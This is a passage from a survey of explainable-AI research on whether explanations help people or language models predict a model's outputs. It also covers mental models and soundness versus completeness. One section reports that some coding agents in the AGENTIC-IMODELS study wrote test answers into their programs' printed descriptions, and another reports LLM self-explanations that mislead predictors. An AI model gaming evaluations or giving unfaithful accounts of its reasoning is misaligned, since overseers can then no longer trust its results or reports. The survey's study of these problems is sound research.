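Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test items because many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the network's output, then predicted what the network would output if the input were edited. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one, so any improvement should come from the explanations.

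Before seeing explanations, people averaged 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Method | What the person sees | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights from a small linear model fitted around this input | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
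| Anchor | A rule under which the output almost always stays the same | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | A series of edits that flips the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | The most similar stored case and the features behind the match | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on incomes and Prototype's on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible values from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for Prototype. Even if no method worked, we would expect about one of the 20 results to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Prototype method also replaces the network's final layer with its own, so its users were predicting the outputs of a slightly different model.

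In one failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. After an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes, the network rated the sentence negative. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it couldn't help anyone predict the new rating. Similarly, "refused because the debt ratio exceeds 40%" accurately explains one of the loan tree's refusals, but the applicant can't use it to predict what will happen if she gets her ratio down to 39%.

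People also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the system's output better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. The data were too sparse to rule out a modest link. Still, asking users whether they like an explanation seems a poor substitute for testing how well it helps them predict the output.

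### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

A language model can explain its own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked whether these explanations help people predict what the model will answer. The model was GPT-4, then almost three years old, and the questions were yes-or-no puzzles about general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They also had language models make the predictions, which the next section covers.

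Twenty-eight student volunteers worked on 50 questions, each with seven altered versions. Some alterations replaced a key word, weakened "all" to "some" or added a relevant fact. Others introduced a condition meant to reverse the right answer. One question asked whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, and its altered version supposed that the sea was 4,000 metres higher. Participants saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question, first without its explanation and later with it.

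Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth call the improvement modest and uneven. The rise in confidence seems more important, because the explanations made people much surer of predictions that were hardly any better.

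The type of alteration affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 76% to 82% when the alteration added facts, and from 36% to 40% when it reversed conditions. The last two figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so people must have had the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would respond rather than merely guessing. A researcher could therefore make the same model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing different questions.

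Participants' comments suggest that the explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also covered the new question, but could mislead when they included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to it. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of people abandoning correct predictions.

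Participants were instructed to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own. But a person's own knowledge is a good clue to what a capable model will answer, so participants could still use theirs to make the prediction.

### How much a correct prediction proves

Anyone who defines simulatability as prediction has to decide whether to count a person's overall score or only the improvement due to an explanation. If a lender's model refuses 95% of applicants, a person who always predicts "refuse" will be right 95% of the time. The overall score makes the model look highly simulatable, even though the person has learned nothing about how it distinguishes between applicants. Balancing the test items reveals this problem but makes the test unlike ordinary use. Hase and Bansal's participants saw a network that was wrong on half the items, though it would normally be wrong on fewer than one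 in five. Their scores show how well people could predict both its mistakes and its successes, but not how often it would surprise them in practice.

It is also unclear how close a prediction has to be to count as correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could measure the distance between a prediction and the model's output in dollars, and with yes-or-no outputs the question doesn't arise. With many possible outputs, nearly every attempt at an exact prediction fails. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people predict a program's next move on a board of 36 squares. They propose giving partial credit based on how highly the program rated the move the person chose. That works for programs that score all their options, but it is harder to see what would count as nearly predicting a page of text.

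The deepest disagreement is over whether prediction shows understanding at all. Hase and Bansal value prediction as a sign that a person understands *why* the model produces its outputs. Rudin's imagined rearrest model is a counterexample, because a person who wrongly believed that it used race could still predict most of its outputs. A counterfactual test would catch the error only if the testers thought to change a defendant's race and leave everything else alone. The person would then expect the output to change, but it would stay the same.

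## Language models in place of human predictors

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Hase and Bansal's 32 students gave too few responses to tell most of the explanation methods apart. Many researchers now use a language model as the predictor instead, often having it do the counterfactual task first without the explanation and then with it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) notes that earlier researchers either asked people to predict or trained a small "student" model to imitate the original model. The paper uses a language model as the predictor and treats that model's accuracy as a measure of faithfulness.

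Using language models as predictors removes the human limits that Lipton's idea of a "reasonable time" depended on. A program could run a copy of the lender's network, or of one with a billion parameters, and predict every output correctly. If that counted, every model would be simulatable, and the term wouldn't distinguish one model from another. Researchers avoid this by restricting the predictor, usually to some text about the model, with no access to the weights and no way to run it. But they choose these restrictions, and what a predictor can do within them changes with each new language model, so the model being explained could become more simulatable from one year to the next without anyone altering it.

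Language models also may not predict as people do. Hong and Roth compared a language model judge with their 28 volunteers on the same questions about GPT-4. The judge's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while random guesses would match about half the time. A language model's score is therefore weak evidence of what a person would learn from the same explanation.

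### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, measure the share of a predictor's errors that an explanation removes. They call it Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose a predictor gets 70 out of 100 answers right without explanations and 79 right with them. The explanations removed a net 9 of the 30 errors, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means they made the predictions less accurate.

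Dividing by the room for improvement can change how models rank. Explanations from GPT-5 nano raised accuracy by 10.0 percentage points and those from GPT-5.2 by 9.6, but GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher NSG (34.7% against 32.8%) because predictions about it were more accurate to begin with. The division also makes NSG unstable when predictors are already very accurate. At a starting accuracy of 98%, one more correct answer in a hundred gives an NSG of 50%.

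Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records that they turned into sentences. A question might describe a patient's age, chest pain and test results and ask whether the patient has heart disease. The other question in the pair described a record from the same table that differed in at most two features. They used existing records instead of editing them because edits can produce cases that rarely occur, such as an executive with a very low salary. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Five language models acted as predictors, and three of them made predictions for more than 122,000 cases each, far more than a study with volunteers could collect.

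On average, every model's explanations helped. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also a small model. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models. A perfect score was impossible because the models didn't always answer the same question the same way. A predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations.

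NSG also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (an NSG of −30.4%).

For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The researchers count an explanation as highly misleading even if the predictors would have been wrong without it, so some of these explanations may have failed to help rather than misled anyone.

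### From predictive help to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make anyone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. They then use NSG to measure faithfulness, which requires inferring that an explanation is faithful because it improves predictions. But some unfaithful explanations may also improve predictions, even if every faithful one does.

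Suppose the lender's network relied on applicants' age, but its explanations attributed refusals to a short time in the job. Younger applicants tend to have shorter job histories, so a predictor that used the explanation would often be right. Comparing two applicants who differed only in years in the job would reveal the error, but not if they also differed in age. Mayne and colleagues allow two features to differ, so some of their pairs could count in favor of the false explanation.

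A faithful explanation can also fail to help with prediction. In another dilemma, five people would die whichever way the car went, and GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked one option arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but didn't help. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG can't account for explanations like this.

They also tested another possible reason for their results, that any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet's stressed low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the question was changed so that the employee had been there longer and was better educated,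 the two models disagreed. All five predictors got the new answer right with the model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

Models' own explanations produced a higher NSG than explanations from outside models in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is decent evidence that they contain something specific to the model. But outside explanations still achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with outside explanations, and for Gemma 3 it was 35.0% and 33.2%. An outside model can only guess at another model's criteria, but it may guess correctly because language models often judge cases alike. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself.

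Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a real benefit, and for prediction it is. Still, an explanation that merely sounded firm about the original answer might have had a similar effect.

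The measure also depends on how easily the predictor can use the text. For the Qwen models, short explanations written for users gave a higher NSG than the models' own reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the traces.

Other researchers distinguish predictive help from faithfulness. Hong and Roth say that their results don't show explanations to be faithful, because a persuasive story told afterwards can also improve predictions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems convincing) and utility (whether it helps someone achieve a goal), and lists predicting a model's behaviour under utility. Sun also trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and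 found that the improvement didn't consistently carry over to others, which is a reason for caution about any single measure. NSG seems best read as a measure of usefulness to particular predictors. The difference between a model's own explanations and outside ones bears more directly on faithfulness, but it is small.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A language model often has enough information about the subject to answer without any explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this situation, in which four language models had to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers did tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a short biography or the emotion in an online comment. Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers chose test items so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on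 half.

With nothing but a description of the task and the names of the classes, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets. That is surprisingly high. The score on balanced items is

score = ½ × (share matched where the classifier was right) + ½ × (share matched where it was wrong)

Even a predictor that matched every correct output would get only 0.5 from the first half of the sum. To reach 0.7 it needs another 0.2, so it must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. With 50 correct outputs and 50 errors, it must give the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 20 inputs.

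Balancing the items stops a predictor from succeeding just by giving the right answers, but it can still succeed by making the same mistakes as the classifier. Two programs might well make the same mistake on an ambiguous sentence.

Poché and colleagues propose the shortcut hypothesis, which holds that predictions come mainly from what the language model has already learned about the task and that explanations change them only a little. Explanations produced small but statistically significant gains for most of the predictors, and very different explanations could lead to the same score. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the class "dentist", while another offered "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" as evidence for it. The second explanation looks far more informative, yet both methods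 averaged 0.712. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictor's own judgement was less useful. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove that predictors didn't use the explanations elsewhere. The predictors were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently.

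One remedy is to hide the class names. If the lender's outputs are "A" and "B" instead of "approve" and "refuse", a predictor can't answer from general knowledge because the letters don't show which decision they stand for. But an explanation can reveal their meaning. Given "The model chose B because this looks like a refusal", the predictor can decode the letters and go back to judging applicants from general knowledge, without learning anything about the 40% threshold.

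Poché and colleagues built an empty explanation of this kind, which only matched each hidden class with its real name. It beat every genuine method they tested. They argue that replacing the names inside the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym could reveal the same thing. They recommend including an empty explanation in any such test so that researchers can see how much of a method's score might come from leaks.

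NSG is less vulnerable to the shortcut because it subtracts the predictor's score without the explanation. Knowing the right answers would also have helped little in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, since the Qwen models they studied were right only 49% to 62% of the time on average. However, the subtraction can't remove general information about the task that the explanation itself supplies, and the success of outside explanations suggests that explanations supplied a lot of it.

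Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a stricter test. They kept only the changed questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from that of the model under study, so the predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. On two of their four main datasets, reading the model's reasoning improved predictions by only 1.5 percentage points over seeing the original answer alone. They then trained the model to write reasoning that led to better predictions, which raised the advantage to 2.4 points on one of these datasets and 3 on the other. On the remaining two, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to guess, not because of its reasoning.

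### Stronger predictors gain less

In Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4 and two other models, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. Their human volunteers had gained 2 points. Some of the judges' gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer, since a judge could apparently decline to guess. The stronger judge gained less because it did better to begin with. On questions with added facts, it was right 63% of the time before seeing any explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one.

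Mayne and colleagues' predictors show the same pattern. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalising, as these figures give an NSG of 34% for the weaker predictor and 23% for the stronger one.

When explainability is defined by prediction, the score depends on both the model and the predictor. If the score is the predictor's final accuracy, a model becomes more explainable whenever someone builds a better predictor. If it is the gain in accuracy from an explanation, the same explanation loses value as predictors improve. The score therefore means little unless the researcher names the predictor.

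The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps the predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared rationales that models wrote themselves with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most influenced an output. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, using 1,204 pairs in all. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

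| What the predictor saw | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| A justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The attribution, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
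| The most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

A stiff template that quoted one sentence from the passage worked much better than a smoother paraphrase, so fluent wording was clearly no advantage. The success of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. In the pair's earlier study, it did no better than justifications written afterwards, and among Mayne and colleagues' Qwen models it did worse.

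The reading task may explain this, since reasoning about a passage can contain information that helps with other questions about it. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. A model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor correctly switched from a made-up date to "no answer". Any careful reader could have supplied that fact about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still added 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for Llama's own answers.

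### Models that agents can read

If language models are going to read explanations, developers can also design predictive models that language models can easily interpret. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, did this for data analysis, which people increasingly delegate to AI agents. They had coding agents write and repeatedly revise programs that predict a number from a table of data. Each program had to predict accurately and print a description of itself that a language model could use.

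Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests to score the descriptions. In each test, a language model, usually GPT-4o, is given only the printed text and must answer a question about the program's behaviour. One description was essentially y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. If the question is what the program predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the language model should answer about 5.97. In other tests, it must say which input matters most, how the prediction changes when an input does, or what input would produce a given output. GPT-4o failed a test of this last type on the same formula, although the formula contained all the information required to answer.

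Singh and colleagues let the coding agents see 43 of the tests and held back the other 157. TabPFN, a neural network that was the most accurate of the older models, passed only 17% of the held-back tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted far less accurately. One of the new programs, HingeEBM, passed 71% and came close to TabPFN in accuracy, and another passed 80% but predicted somewhat less accurately. Some programs did well only on the tests the agents could see, and the researchers often found the answers written into those programs' printed descriptions.

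The new programs also helped agents carry out complete analyses. On 13 datasets with expert analyses for comparison, four agents improved their scores by 8% to 73% when they had access to the programs. The agent that scored highest without the programs gained the least. Pointing agents to existing packages of interpretable models in the same way made little difference. A language model graded the analyses, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that scores improved.

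A reader can score well on these tests without understanding the program that makes the predictions. HingeEBM prints a simple slope for each input but predicts with a more precise calculation. Singh and colleagues examined ten leading programs and found that in eight of them, the coding agent had designed the display separately from the predictor. Where the two differ, the printed text is a post-hoc explanation and may be unfaithful, even though it comes from the program itself.

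Singh and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the descriptions. People may well be able to, because the coding agents kept the descriptions short by limiting the depth of trees or the number of inputs, much as researchers had long done for human readers. GPT-4o evidently had trouble with long descriptions too. These programs are therefore poor examples of models that only a machine can simulate.

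The loan tree with two million nodes is a better example. A program could read all 42,000 pages and answer any question about the tree, while no person could take it in. We could reasonably call the tree explainable to the program, and this could help a regulator search it automatically for unfair rules. But telling a refused applicant only that the lender's model was explainable would be misleading. She could ask an agent to read the tree for her, but she would have only the agent's account and would need some way of knowing whether it was faithful.

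## Functional and structural mental models

If the applicant's agent gave her a good summary of the two-million-node tree, she would have some idea of how the lender decides, though she still couldn't work through the tree by hand or predict most of its outputs. She would rely on that idea when choosing whether to pay off debt or wait another year before reapplying. Psychologists call this a mental model, meaning a person's internal representation of a system, used to understand, predict and act on it. Some researchers judge an explanation by the mental model people form from it. They distinguish a functional model, which is knowledge of how to use a system, from a structural model, which is knowledge of how it works.

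### Where the distinction came from

Hudson's *Mental Models, Metaphor and Design* credits the idea of mental models to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events, to reason and to explain. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird turned this into a theory of reasoning, in which people draw conclusions by imagining the situation that the premises describe and checking what is true in it.

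Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, found that the models people form of machines are incomplete and unstable. People forgot details, confused similar devices, and had trouble "running" a model in their heads to see what would happen. They also kept up superstitious habits they knew were unnecessary, because these took little effort. Some calculator users, for instance, pressed the clear key several times when once was enough.

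Several researchers of the 1980s used "mental model" only for knowledge of how a system works. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on what software users know, distinguishes mental models from memorised sequences of actions. On one university's computers, for example, many people printed a file by typing two lines of near-nonsense and changing only the file name, with no theory of what the computer was doing.

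Later teaching materials count both sorts of knowledge as mental models. In *User Modelling*, a set of lecture notes, a functional model is procedural knowledge of how to use a device, and a structural model is an internalised picture of how the device works. Hudson gives the example of someone who always shuts down a PC before switching it off but doesn't know why.

### Using a light switch and understanding it

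In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) used the distinction between functional and structural models to study how well people understood a program that recommends music. By their definition, someone with a functional (or shallow) model of a computer knows how to use it but not how it works in detail, while a structural (or deep) model provides "a detailed understanding of how and why it works".

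Sokol and Flach illustrate the definitions with a light switch. A person with a functional model knows that flipping the switch makes the bulb light up, while a person with a structural model knows that the switch closes an electrical circuit, so electrons move and heat the bulb's filament until it glows. The functional model is useful only for operating light switches, whereas the structural one applies to many other circuits. Sokol and Flach also liken functional understanding to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

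A shallow model can support correct predictions. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, describe a novice who believes that a computer remembers what she types once she presses "save". This belief is enough for her to predict that she will lose her work if she turns the computer off without saving. A person can therefore pass a test of forward simulation without a structural model.

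The extreme case is what Young called a surrogate, a stand-in that always gives the same outputs as the real system but may produce them in a completely different way. Someone with a mental surrogate of the lender's network would predict every decision correctly but be unable to explain any of them. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reports that Young found it very difficult to construct an adequate surrogate even for a pocket calculator, so perhaps nobody has one for the lender's network.

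### When something goes wrong

Kulesza and colleagues argue that structural models matter especially when things go wrong. They point out that knowing how to use a computer doesn't mean you can fix one that won't turn on. If you only know that the button starts the computer, you can do little more than press it again. But if you know that electricity passes from the socket through a cable and a power supply to the circuit board, you can check each of these in turn.

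The same goes for the loan tree. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's debt ratio as 53% instead of 35%, and the application is refused despite an income of 90,000. A colleague who knows the four rules will check the debt ratio first, because only rule 1 can lead to a refusal at that income. Someone who knows only how to submit applications has no reason to suspect one entry more than another.

Kieras and Bovair tested the value of this kind of knowledge in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; journal version 1984). They taught 40 people to operate a small panel of switches, buttons and lights to make one light flash. Half the participants, the rote group, learned only ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The other half learned the same procedures after studying a diagram of what was supposedly inside the device. They read that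 the panel controlled the phasers (energy weapons) on the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster and then to a main and a secondary accumulator, and the operator selected which accumulator supplied the phasers.

People who had studied the diagram took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. The gap was widest for two malfunctions in which one accumulator had failed and the operator had to switch to the other. The rote group took two to three times as long to learn the procedures for these.

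Kieras and Bovair had also put pointless steps into some of the procedures. If the booster's light stays off, for example, the phasers can't fire, so there is no reason to press the firing button. A week later, the diagram group skipped these steps in 48% of the cases where they could, and the rote group in 16%.

In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five with the diagram averaged 7.4 actions on their first attempt, using a method that needed at least 7. Four of the five without it averaged 26 actions to find a method that needed only 5. Some participants without the diagram suspected the experimenters of tricking them or changing the rules. Those without the diagram caught up with practice, and by their third round of malfunctions they needed about 8 actions each time, the same as the diagram group in its second round.

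These results support Kulesza and colleagues' claim, with some qualifications. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if people need to infer what to do and can infer it from that knowledge. Almost anyone can make a phone call without knowing how the telephone network operates, and most people can replace a dead light bulb without thinking about circuits. An expert with a practised procedure for every common fault may not need a structural model either. Structural models seem to matter most when people face a fault they have no procedure for.

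Structural models also take time to learn. The diagram group spent 19 minutes learning how the device worked, which saved them less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures. And people don't always use what they know. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers wouldn't fire, so the fault had to be in the phasers and trying the other accumulator couldn't help. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week after training, only 11% of the diagram group and 21% of the rote group handled this fault correctly.

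### How deep a structural model has to go

Kulesza and colleagues don't say how detailed a "detailed understanding" must be. Sokol and Flach's explanation of the light bulb stops at moving electrons and a hot filament, and they note that even this simplifies the physics. An explanation could stop earlier, at the circuit, or go on to explain why hot objects glow, which leads to quantum theory. Nobody understands a light bulb in every detail, so a structural model must be allowed to leave some out.

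In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) tested which parts of the *Star Trek* lesson had helped. Thirty people each received one of four kinds of preparation, then had to work out how to operate the panel. One group learned the whole lesson. Another learned only which controls and components were on which path. For this group, Kieras removed the story, gave the parts uninformative names, such as "pulser" for the phasers, and did not explain what they did. A third group learned the invented physics of phasers, including antimatter and "energon rings", but not what any of the controls did. The last group learned nothing about the inside of the device. The table shows the average number of actions people tried before finishing each task.

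| | Without the *Star Trek* story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't learn the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Learned the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The difference between 24.3 and 17.7 was small enough to be due to chance. The benefit came from knowing which parts were connected to which. People who had read about pulsers couldn't have said what a pulser was or why the device needed one, but they did as well as those who had learned the full explanation.

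This suggests that a structural model can be quite shallow and still be useful. Kieras and Bovair had already proposed deciding what to include by whether the information lets users infer how to reach their goals. On this view, the right depth depends on the task. Someone wiring a lamp only needs to understand the circuit, but an engineer who wants filaments to last longer also needs some physics.

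After the first experiment, most of the rote group had realised that one switch turned on the power, and some said that the selector chose between different paths or circuits, although nobody had taught them this. So people with a functional model often have fragments of a structural one, and it seems better to treat the difference as a matter of degree. According to UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models*, though, structural models are hard to acquire just by using a system.

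With a trained model, there is at least a natural place to stop adding detail. Anyone who knows the four rules of the loan tree knows everything that determines its outputs, and learning how the lender's computer stores numbers would add nothing. But knowing everything that determines a model's outputs doesn't always satisfy Kulesza and colleagues' definition, which requires knowing both *how* the model works and *why* it works that way. A person could memorise all 13 parameters of the small loan network and know exactly how it reaches each decision, without being able to say why it combines income and debt as it does.

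### Soundness and completeness

Both types of mental model can be wrong. A person has a faulty functional model if she holds a light switch down for ten seconds because she thinks the bulb needs it, and a faulty structural model if she thinks the switch sends a message to the power station, which then sends electricity. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* cites a study by Mayer and Bayman in which experienced calculator users disagreed about when the machine does the sum, so at least some of them must have been wrong despite their experience. Some thought it happened when they pressed a number, some when they pressed plus, and some when they pressed equals.

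To describe the quality of explanations, Kulesza and colleagues borrowed two terms from logic in 2013. Logicians call a system of deduction sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every truth. For explanations, the definitions are:

- Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth").
- Completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers the whole system ("the whole truth").

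An explanation can be sound or complete without being both. "The lender refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40%" is a sound explanation of the loan tree, but it is incomplete because it leaves out three of the four rules. The lender could instead explain the tree by presenting the linear loan model, which combines the same three inputs into a single score. That explanation would be about as complete as possible, since it covers all three inputs and every possible applicant, but it would be unsound because the tree doesn't calculate a score. The linear model gives the right answer for the refused applicant, but it would approve someone with an income of 90,000 and a debt ratio of 41%, whom the tree refuses. Kulesza and colleagues give a similar example of an unsound explanation, in which a program's decisions are explained with a simpler model than the one it uses. Their 2013 experiment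 varied soundness and completeness separately.

Soundness is similar to faithfulness but not identical to it. If the lender tells the refused applicant about the 40% rule, the statement is sound because it is true of the tree. But it is an unfaithful explanation of her refusal, because her ratio was 35% and that rule didn't produce the decision.

Completeness depends partly on the type of mental model. Kulesza and colleagues wrote in 2012 that structural models are more complete than functional ones. If the "whole system" includes its inner workings, a functional model can't be complete, even for someone who knows what every button does, though it can still be perfectly sound.

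Sokol and Flach attribute the terms completeness and soundness to Kulesza and colleagues but change their meaning. They describe completeness as generality, or how truthful someone's understanding is overall, and soundness as specificity, or how accurate it is for a particular phenomenon. In their example, an understanding of gravity is complete because it applies to many events besides a pencil falling off a desk. A sound understanding accurately describes one event, such as a pencil falling because someone left it on a slanted surface.

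These are different distinctions. "A higher income never counts against an applicant" is true of the loan tree for everyone who applies, so it is very general, but it is far from a complete account of the tree. It is also sound in the original sense without being specific to anyone. Sokol and Flach warn that an explanation that is complete but not sound is likely to be too broad to be informative. Under the original definitions, the problem with such an explanation is that parts of it are false. The lender's imaginary scoring formula is precise and informative, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it.

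### Other uses of the same words

Researchers in neighbouring fields also contrast "functional" with "structural" or a similar term, but often mean something different. Sokol and Flach compare Kulesza and colleagues' two types with the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's distinction between functional and mechanistic understanding. Mechanistic understanding concerns parts, processes and causes, and is much like a structural model. Functional understanding concerns what a thing is *for*, which a person can know without knowing how to use it, or the reverse. Some of Kieras and Bovair's rote group could make the light flash but said they didn't know what the device was for. In the follow-up, people who had learned only the invented physics knew the device was for firing phasers, but needed almost three times as many actions as those who knew the connections.

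In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel applies the terms "functional" and "structural" to what a person knows about a computer program. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program follows, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Creel adds run transparency, which means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. A person can have one kind of transparency without another because programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways. Programmers can also stop knowing which algorithm their program follows. In climate models, for example, they often add small fixes that have no scientific rationale but keep the program working, and these may change the algorithm that the whole program follows.

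In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) uses "functional understanding" to mean grasping a model through its input-output behaviour. He contrasts it with understanding why a model made a particular decision and with "objectual" understanding, which means grasping how the whole model works internally. He argues that functional understanding falls short of what explainable AI is meant to achieve. His functional understanding is closer to Young's surrogate than to Kulesza and colleagues' functional model, because many people can use a program without being able to predict much of what it will do.

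In cognitive science, "functional" and "structural" can describe a program that models the human mind, rather than a person's model of a program. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program functional if it matches people's outputs and structural to the extent that its internal processes match theirs. The paper criticises claims about Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but on one standard task, other language models came close to it with no special training, just information about how the task worked. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that good predictions don't show that Centaur thinks as people do, much as a person who predicts a model's outputs well may not know how it works.

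They also face the problem of where structure stops. A model of the mind that left nothing out would be another mind, and they quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best material model of a cat is another cat, "or preferably the same" one. Their answer is to treat functional and structural as the ends of a continuum. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, propose a way to measure a program's position on it. They list the mechanisms that psychological theories attribute to people and give them weights that add up to 1. A program's structural score S is the total weight of the mechanisms it implements, and its functional/structural ratio is

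(1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

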